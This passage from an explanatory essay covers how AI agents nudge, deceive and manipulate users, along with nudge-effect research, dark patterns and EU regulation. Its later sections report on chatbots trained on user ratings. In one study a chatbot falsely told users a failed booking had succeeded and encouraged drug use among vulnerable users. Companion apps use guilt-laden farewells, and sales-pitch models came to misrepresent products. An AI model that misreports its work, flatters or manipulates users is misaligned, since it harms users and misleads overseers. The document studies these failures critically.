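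Thaler and Sunstein wanted governments and employers to use nudges to make people better off by their own standards. Their definition of a nudge does not require this aim, and Burr and colleagues drop it in their 2018 framework, where the agent nudges to reach its own goal and the user may gain or lose. Thaler later adopted the word "sludge" for designs that keep people from doing what is good for them, such as a rebate form that few customers will finish.

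The 2018 framework also specifies that nudges work by targeting heuristics and biases. A plain calorie label is a nudge under the 2008 definition but only information under the 2018 one, because it could help even a perfectly rational shopper.

### Five techniques and the shortcuts behind them

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. It relies on inertia, on people's tendency to read a preselected option as a recommendation, and on loss aversion, since switching can feel like giving up something they already have. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new staff in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among people hired shortly before the change. Many automatically enrolled staff also stayed at the low default contribution, which few employees had chosen when they signed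 up themselves.

One way to judge a default is to compare its results with what people choose when they must decide without one. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. When donating was the default, 82% stayed with it, but when not donating was the default, only 42% agreed to donate. The donation default was therefore much closer to what people chose for themselves. The preselected flight B in the earlier example fails this test, because nobody who compared the two flights chose it.

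Avoiding a default takes some effort. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that people who never look at the paperwork can regain their full choice only by spending time on it. In the 2018 framework, that time is a small condition on the other options. A preselected box that takes one click to change is a nudge, but the four pages between Amazon's customers and the cancel button were coercion. Thaler and Sunstein make the same distinction by requiring that a nudge be easy to avoid, though they don't specify how easy.

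An agent can order options to exploit a heuristic that Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose three kettles are worth 12, 15 and 20 to a user who stops at the first one worth at least 10. The user will take whichever kettle is listed first. An agent that earns most from the kettle worth 12 can put it at the top, leaving the user 8 worse off than with the best kettle, although all three remain on the page.

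Framing presents the same facts as a gain or a loss. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72% preferred the safer programme to a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. A shop can describe a £5 price difference as a discount for paying early or a surcharge for paying late. Koralus cautions that framing effects strong enough to matter are harder to find than popular books imply, and that some shrink as people gain experience of trading.

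Social proof works because other people's choices are often good evidence. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for such a comment, and because later voters copied earlier ones, its final score was 25% higher on average. The experiment was deception in the 2018 sense because the added votes were fake, but a site can use the same heuristic honestly by displaying genuine votes prominently.

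A well-timed nudge, such as a fitness tracker's bedtime reminder, works because people attend to few things at once and give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Burr and colleagues also describe games that monitor players' attention and change the gameplay just before players lose interest, probably to keep them near the parts that cost money.

### Nudges that adapt to one person

An agent can arrange options differently for each user and rearrange them after every click, whereas a supermarket shelf looks the same to every shopper. The legal scholar Karen Yeung named this technique the "hypernudge" in a 2017 paper. She described feedback running in several directions: the user's behaviour changes what they see next, data about that behaviour goes back to the system's designer, and patterns across the whole population change what each individual sees. A route planner does all of this within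 seconds when it uses other drivers' speeds to recalculate after a wrong turn.

An agent that chooses a nudge for each user can outperform a fixed nudge because people respond differently to the same nudge. Suppose half of a shop's users buy 12% of the time when they see a truthful "bestseller" label and 4% of the time when they see "two left in stock", while the other half respond the opposite way. If the shop shows everyone the same label, users buy 8% of the time on average. An agent that knows which label works better for each user raises this to 12%, increasing sales by half without changing any price or product.

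Learning which half a person belongs to can take a while. The agent starts at 50%. If a user buys after seeing "bestseller", the probability that they are the kind who respond to it rises to

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75%

If they do not buy, it only falls to

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.96) ≈ 48%

About 13 refusals in a row would move the estimate as far as one purchase does. An agent that relied on purchases alone would therefore learn slowly about each person, so deployers have a reason to record smaller signals, such as where someone pauses, and to use data from similar users. Burr and colleagues add that an agent might learn how susceptible someone is to particular nudges, and they link this susceptibility to how much the person enjoys thinking things through.

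The same method can serve the user. A fitness device also uses an adaptive nudge if it detects that its wearer ignores morning messages but responds to evening ones, and times its messages accordingly. Yeung worried about who holds the data and sets the goal. Users cannot easily see how their page differs from anyone else's, so they have no common display to complain about.

### How much nudges change behaviour

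*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of more than 440 results from over 200 studies, provides the most cited estimate of how much nudges affect behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.43, where d is the difference between the nudged and control groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen nudged person would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

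Mertens and colleagues detected moderate publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe and reanalysed the data. They averaged across many statistical models, some of which estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, while others test whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. After this adjustment, the average effect fell to 0.04, or a 51% chance in the comparison above.

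| Kind of nudge | Examples | Original d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Social comparisons, clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Defaults, less effort | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | Reminders, commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The reply's title refers to all nudges, but the strength of the evidence varied by type. For information nudges, the data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1. For all nudges together, the data were almost neutral, but they favoured an effect by about 3 to 1 when the analysis used only the most precise result from each study. The corrected estimate for structural nudges could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Defaults, which matter most to a deployer that designs its own pages, therefore remain the best candidate for a real and sizeable effect.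 The evidence for social proof is weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) pooled 89 studies of messages about other people's healthy behaviour and found a small average effect that disappeared after a similar correction.

A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), also found a corrected average near zero, but put more weight on how widely the effects vary and how little anyone knows about the conditions in which nudges work. The research-methods blog Data Colada went further and argued that averaging such different interventions produces a meaningless number, a criticism that applies to the corrected averages as much as to the original one.

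DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, whether or not it had worked, so they didn't have to guess what went unpublished. In 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

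The sample sizes in DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper help explain how this happens. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each nudged group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. A result in such a trial has to reach roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that threshold only if chance tripled the measured effect, and those were the trials that journals published. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people per group and could detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

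The government average probably understates what a company can achieve. The working paper left out the one trial that changed a default, and the agencies mostly sent letters and emails. A company can also test many nudges and use the best one. Suppose it has 20 designs whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If it tests them on enough users to identify the best, that design will add about 3.7 points on average. Wide variation around a small average is a problem for a ministry that wants a reliable tool, but it helps an agent that can run thousands of tests and keep the most effective designs.

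Later evidence has not settled how large the average effect of nudges is. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The pooled effect was 0.27, which remained after one kind of bias correction but fell to almost zero under another. Effects were larger for food and environmental choices than for health. The review suggests that nudges work better on one-off decisions than on behaviour that takes daily effort. If so, they should work relatively well on clicks and purchases.

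### Matching adverts to personality

Burr and colleagues' main evidence for adaptive nudging was a set of experiments by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and co-authors (2017), which reached 3.5 million people through Facebook adverts. The researchers inferred two traits, extraversion and openness to experience, from the pages people had "liked" instead of measuring them directly. They then showed each audience adverts that either matched or clashed with the trait. A beauty retailer's advert for extraverts told women to dance as if no one were watching, and its advert for introverts said that beauty doesn't have to shout. Matched adverts produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

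Those percentages are increases over a low purchase rate. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. At that rate, a 50% increase means about 6 extra sales per 100,000 people reached.

The design also had a serious weakness. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's delivery system shows each advert to the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to it, rather than to a random sample. The extraverts who saw the party advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, and this could explain some of the apparent effect of the wording. Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to have produced their pattern of results, but we cannot be certain of that without random assignment.

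A deployer may not care whether its wording persuades people or its delivery system finds people who were already willing, because it earns the same money either way. The difference matters to the user, because wording that plays on someone's personality is a nudge, while finding someone who already wants a lipstick is closer to trading. Burr and colleagues called the study clear evidence that agents can significantly control behaviour, but the study's design can't support a claim that strong.

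Properly randomised experiments have since given mixed results. Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political adverts as somewhat more persuasive when a language model had matched them to their personality. Matz and colleagues (2024) also found benefits from messages that ChatGPT had personalised. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) measured the views of more than 8,000 people after they read political messages from GPT-4. The messages changed people's views, but those tailored to a reader's demographics and politics did no better than untailored ones. This study doesn't directly contradict the others, because it tailored messages to different traits. But it measured opinions rather than ratings of persuasiveness, and a reader can rate an advert as persuasive without being persuaded by it. These experiments used a single message or a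 short series, and none tested an agent that learns from one person for months.

### Dark patterns and drawn-out goodbyes

Commercial designs can have much larger effects than government letters. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan at the end of a survey. Of those shown plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, 11% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including an accept button marked "recommended", no immediate way to decline, and a request for reasons from those who tried, and 26% accepted. A third group also had to sit through timed screens of information before they could finish declining, and 42% accepted.

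Raising the plan's monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 did not significantly change how many people signed up. If people had been weighing the plan's value against the bother of refusing, more would have refused at the higher price. The aggressive version annoyed participants, but the mild one caused little resentment. A company could therefore use the mild version to more than double its sign-ups without many complaints. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to it.

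A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people did had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. In the 2018 taxonomy, hidden information and trick questions are deception and obstruction is coercion, so only the weaker techniques were nudges. The large effects of dark patterns are therefore poor evidence that nudging in the strict sense is powerful, even though researchers and journalists often call such designs nudges.

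Users of chatbots designed as friends or romantic partners tend to announce that they are leaving, which gives the chatbots a new opportunity to influence them at that moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and co-authors, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. Roughly 40% of the replies used one of six emotional tactics. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, and some described the character taking hold of the user's arm. One wellness app never used any of these tactics, so companion chatbots don't have to reply this way.

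De Freitas and co-authors then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. They were also more likely to say they would abandon the app and speak badly of it. A system rewarded for the number of messages would be rewarded for angry replies too.

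These tactics fall into different types. When a chatbot describes gripping the user's arm, the imagery is coercive, but the user can still close the app, so the tactic is a nudge through politeness and sympathy. A hint at a new photograph is a nudge through curiosity if the photograph exists, and deception otherwise. A guilt appeal implies that somebody will suffer if the user leaves. It is harder to classify because whether it causes a false belief depends on what the user already thinks about the chatbot.

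### Whether nudging can respect autonomy

Autonomy, in most philosophical accounts, is the ability to govern one's own behaviour. Burr and colleagues separate its effects from effects on utility, which gives four combinations:

- More autonomy, more utility. A site explains the difference between two tariffs, and the user picks the one that suits them.
- Less autonomy, more utility. An employer enrols staff in a good pension by default, and most never think about it.
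- More autonomy, less utility. A user ignores good recommendations to browse the whole catalogue, and ends up with something worse.
- Less autonomy, less utility. A booking site preselects a flight that few customers would choose if they compared the two.

Which combination a nudge belongs to depends partly on what autonomy requires. On Harry Frankfurt's account, people govern themselves when they act on desires they want to have. Someone who wants to want sleep, but keeps watching because the next video starts automatically, acts against this higher-order desire. Switching autoplay off by default would then support their autonomy, even though it is also a nudge. On relational accounts, autonomy depends on whether people have real opportunities, so a nudge that makes someone aware of options they had never considered can increase autonomy even if it works through a heuristic.

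Sunstein's main defence of nudging is that it cannot be avoided, because every page has some order and every form has some default. On this view, objecting to nudging seems to mean objecting to choice architecture itself. Burr and colleagues accept that agents cannot help nudging. Koralus disagrees, arguing that many ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same results, and that a layout can exist without anyone having planned it to steer people, just as old cities grew without urban planners. Sunstein is right that a list of flights has to start with one of them, but the deployer still needs to justify putting the flight with the highest commission first.

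Some nudges are meant to get people to think. The philosopher Neil Levy called these "nudges to reason". One example from Burr and colleagues is a prompt that makes users pause and consider whether they trust an upsetting news story before they share it. Twitter tried a similar prompt in 2020. When people were about to share an article they had not opened, Twitter asked whether they wanted to read it first. According to the company, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt.

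Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig use the term "boosts" for interventions that build a skill. A shop could nudge customers by listing the cheaper of two coffees first, or boost them by teaching them to compare prices by weight. A customer who has learned this can work out that 400 g for £3.60 costs £9 a kilo, while 250 g for £2.50 costs £10. When the shop changes the order back, the effect of the nudge should disappear, but the customer still knows how to compare prices in every other shop. An agent that earns commission has little reason to offer boosts, because a skilled customer is harder to steer.

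Kantian critics object even to nudges to reason. They hold that respecting someone as a rational person means giving them considerations they can weigh and reject. A well-timed prompt works by affecting attention, and the designer would use it whether or not the user could see a reason for it. Burr and colleagues attribute a version of this objection to the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who holds that such prompts fail to treat people as capable of deliberating for themselves.

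The objection is more convincing against defaults than against prompts. Users see a prompt and can answer "no", while a default most strongly affects people who never notice it. But even defaults may bypass reasoning less than critics assume. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports evidence that people's susceptibility to nudges depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decided quickly or carefully or whether they were told about the nudge. This also counts against the usual explanation, which Burr and colleagues share, that nudges act on a fast, automatic system of thought.

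Levy later argued that many nudges give people reasons, because a default is an implicit recommendation and it is often sensible to follow one. This supports the employer's good pension default but strengthens the case against the booking agent. If users think a preselected flight is the one that suits most people, when the agent chose it for the commission, they have a false belief about why it is there, and the nudge is partly a deception. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public, and the agent's default would fail the same test. An employer can tell staff why it chose the pension default without losing anything, but if a booking site wrote "preselected because it earns us £40", many customers would probably change flights.

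### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, forbids them to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs users' ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on three practices in particular: giving one choice more prominence than others, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice they have made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The first two are nudges, or close to them, and the third is usually coercion in the 2018 sense.

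Article 25 covers only online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that store users' content and spread it to the public. It does not cover shops that sell only their own goods or most small companies, and it probably does not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one person. It also does not apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, so a preselected flight or a confusing cookie banner would normally fall under those older laws.

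Lawyers disagree about how much this leaves for Article 25 to regulate. If "covered" means "within the scope of", the article applies mainly to non-commercial decisions, such as whether to report illegal content or which posts to trust. If it means "prohibited by", the article could also apply to commercial designs that the directive permits. The first reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, the one European rule written for manipulative interfaces rarely applies to interfaces used for selling.

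In December 2025 the Commission applied Article 25 of the Digital Services Act in a final decision for the first time, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. The Article 25 breach concerned the blue checkmark. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* explains that users could pay for verified status without any meaningful identity check, which gave a deceptive impression that accounts were authentic. The other two breaches concerned X's advertising database and researchers' access to data. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would correct the checkmark. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission has not published the decision, and its text became public only because a US House of Representatives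 committee released it.

The checkmark takes advantage of a heuristic, since people trust a familiar symbol without investigating the account behind it. But the Commission objected that the symbol misled them, so the case was about deception and did not decide when an honest design that merely exploits a bias "materially distorts" a decision. A preliminary finding against Meta in October 2025 comes closer to that question. The Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram put unnecessary steps and confusing designs in the way of users who wanted to report illegal content, a decision that involves no purchase.

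Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which covers a separate case about scam adverts. Proving a material distortion may be easier than the dispute over average effect sizes implies, because regulators need to know only how one design affected one platform's users, and the platform has often measured this in an A/B test. For ordinary shopping, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026 that would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026)).

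## How learning from user feedback selects the type

An agent can come to deceive or nudge users without anyone choosing those methods. Many agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the reward usually depends on what the user did, not why. If a deployer rewards clicks, a click from a misled reader counts as much as one from a reader who found what they wanted.

### Two headlines and a bandit

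Bandit algorithms favour the option that has earned the most so far while still trying others. A simple one on a news site keeps a running click rate for each headline. Nine times in ten it shows the headline with the highest rate, and otherwise it picks one at random so that it keeps learning about the rest.

Suppose the list contains an honest headline and one that promises more than its article delivers:

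| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Value of each click to the user | Total for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 120 | −1 | −120 |
| Honest | 80 | 3 | 240 |

Once the agent has shown each headline 1,000 times, there is an over 99% chance that the misleading one is ahead. The agent then shows that headline about 95% of the time, including random picks. For every 1,000 times it is shown, users lose 120 when they could have gained 240.

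The algorithm selects the headline that draws more clicks, whether or not it is deceptive. If the honest headline drew 130 clicks, the agent would keep it and would be trading with its users. The same process can also select coercion. A company that tests different cancellation procedures and counts only the members it keeps will go on adding pages to the procedure as long as each new page retains a few more people.

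The type of influence an agent learns depends on which options the deployer allows, what the deployer rewards and how soon after each action it measures the result. Readers misled by a headline may visit less often the following month, but an algorithm that credits each click to the headline it has just shown will not attribute the drop in visits to the misleading headline.

### What people want and what they cannot resist

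A deployer that wanted to serve its users might still reward its agent for clicks, because it assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences. Burr and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this, one of which was that people can regret what they choose. In data from the campaign group Time Well Spent and the app Moment, people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% of its users regretted using it. People who install an app to track their phone use are probably more worried about it than most, so the share among all Facebook users may be lower.

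The other reason came from an experiment by Hensinger and co-authors in 2012. They collected the most-clicked "Top Stories" from six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired each with a less popular story from the same section on the same day. A program given only the titles and short descriptions learned to score how appealing a story looked. When the researchers used what it had learned from the BBC's audience to score 33 outlets, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all scored higher than the BBC.

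Yet these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that they were not looking for tabloid stories but could not resist them. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The program scored only the wording, and tabloids may write more enticing headlines. Readers may also choose an outlet for its reliability and then pick the liveliest story in it, which would not be a weakness.

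Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

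The model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. The average results are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

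Here v is the average value of an item while the reflective part is still interested, and W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective part remains interested with probability q. An item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they viewed after they had had enough.

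Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but one gives the user nothing and the other gives them 10. A platform that sees sessions double in length cannot tell from this which change it has made. If p rises any further, the reflective part expects to lose by visiting and stays away. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit.

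When a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. This does not hold for every kind of content, because better quality raises both engagement and utility. The model also assumes that users foresee their own weakness. Someone who underestimated it would keep coming back even though it left them worse off.

The platform in this model has no commercial motive and aims only to make users happy. Changing the business model would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Even a browser plug-in that a user installed to re-rank their feed would have the same problem if it could observe only the user's behaviour.

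### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Language models add a further difficulty, because they can write misleading messages that nobody listed in advance. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. In it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

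In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. No one had instructed the chatbot to mislead users. The false claims became more common because they received good ratings, so they count as deception under the functional definition.

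In another setting, users confided in the chatbot as if it were a therapist, and some of them rated it highly for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the descriptions of these users as gullible.

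Harm this selective is hard to find. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble and wrote the prompts that made simulated users approve of harmful replies. Their experiments therefore show how training on exploitable ratings affects models, but not how often real people give such ratings. The models are also old and small, although the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

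### Sales pitches that compete for customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition between sellers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches for each product and chose one. One training method used only the winning pitches, while the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. Similar experiments covered election campaigns and social media posts, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for harm.

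The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures concern Llama, but they come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes by Llama with a rise in disinformation by Qwen. The matched results for sales and social media are as follows, where a model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against its untrained version:

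| Task and harm | Model | Trained on | Contests won | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | Choices | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
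| | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | Choices | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's misrepresentation increased more than Llama's even though its sales hardly changed, so customers' choices may not have caused the increase. On social media, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled while Llama's fell.

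El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all four cases. The largest increase, for Llama trained on choices and comments, was from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it appeared in all three checks. But disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases. Across all five kinds of harm they measured, the rate rose in 18 of 20 cases with the first audience and in 13 of 20 with the second.

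The measures are rough. "Disinformation" meant any figure that was not in the source material. Pitches were checked for misrepresentation by whether they recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether they were misleading. Still, some pitches were clearly misleading. For example, one trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

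Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason. A researcher could test that by correcting the false claims and seeing whether the pitches still won.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

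A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. An A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response.

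This is good evidence that a company can release a harmful model because people rate it well. It is weaker evidence that the ratings made the model harmful, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

A controlled experiment has since tested the effect of training on real people's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on ratings that people had given to chatbots' replies in 2023. They asked 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to compare the trained models with versions that lacked this training. Participants didn't know which was which. They preferred the trained models. The trained models were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and acted more like friends, by 0.63 points.

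The trained models' replies were also more specific, by 0.46 points, and people valued specificity more than sycophancy. One extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for friendliness. By these estimates, greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the trained models' rating advantage, greater sycophancy for 1.1 and greater friendliness for 0.7. Training on the ratings therefore made the models usefully more specific as well as more sycophantic, and a developer who discarded the ratings would lose both effects.

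The same study tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each participant. GPT-4o ranked the models overall much as people did. But it picked an individual's favourite of four models only 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself, and 40% when it read the real ones, compared with 25% by chance. Simulations may therefore predict the average effect of training reasonably well, but are much less reliable about which people it will affect. An agent trained on simulated users can also learn the simulator's quirks, as *LOGIGEN* (2026) found when it compared simulators with more and less varied replies.

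### Filtering options and training data

When an agent chooses from a fixed list of headlines, the deployer can delete the misleading ones. This is harder with a language model that writes its own text, so developers try to filter what it learns from.

Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and discard harmful ones, even if the user had approved. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false success. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York, and the filter did not catch this. In the 2018 taxonomy, the new behaviour is closer to a nudge than to outright deception, although the chatbot was still hiding the failed booking.

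Mixing in conversations from standard safety datasets worked less well. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, much of the harmful behaviour remained. Scores on safety tests still improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

Another approach is to constrain the training itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to people's biased comparisons of replies, which produce a biased reward that training then exaggerates. It proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, while preventing it from agreeing with users more than it did before training. This constraint addresses one known fault and would not stop a chatbot from lying about bookings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can acquire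 sycophancy from other models' replies as well as from user ratings, even when the training data does not concern agreement.

### Better measures of value

If clicks are a poor measure of value, the deployer can add a better one. Suppose the news site scores each headline by its clicks plus w times the total value that readers report. The misleading headline then scores 120 − 120w and the honest one 80 + 240w, so even a small weight on users' welfare, anything above 1/9, is enough for the agent to choose the honest headline.

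Surveys help only if readers can tell whether they were misled. Suppose misled readers never find out, and report a value of 2 instead of −1. The misleading headline then scores 120 + 240w, which is higher than 80 + 240w however large w is. Surveys can correct for clickbait, which readers soon recognise, but not for a false claim that nobody can check.

Ratings also depend on when users give them. A user who rates the booking chatbot at the end of the conversation does not yet know that they have no ticket, and would rate it very differently on the day of the flight. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. That policy would have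 stopped the April update if the company had trusted its testers' doubts.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little data beyond engagement can help a platform learn which of its content is like crisps and which is like salad. People also seem to prefer being asked. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 when it was based on their stated preferences and judgments, and at 53 when it inferred preferences from other data. But stated ratings produced the flattery, so a deployer needs a check on value other than users' approval.

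### An agent that is unsure of its goal

A more ambitious remedy is to make the agent doubt that its reward is what the designer really wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the reward as evidence about the designer's true goal, given the situations that the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward that works well in those situations:

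P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the design setting)

A higher β means a more competent designer. The agent uses this formula to infer which goals might have led to the stated reward. In a new situation, it evaluates each plan under each plausible goal and picks the plan whose worst outcome is best.

Suppose the designer of the news agent tested it only on honest headlines, where more clicks always meant more benefit to readers. The designer might have wanted either clicks or benefit, since both goals would have led to the same choices. The two goals favour different choices when one of the headlines is misleading. The misleading headline is worth 120 if the goal is clicks and −120 if it is benefit, while the honest one is worth 80 if the goal is clicks and 240 if it is benefit. The agent shows the honest headline because its worst case is 80,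 compared with −120 for the misleading one.

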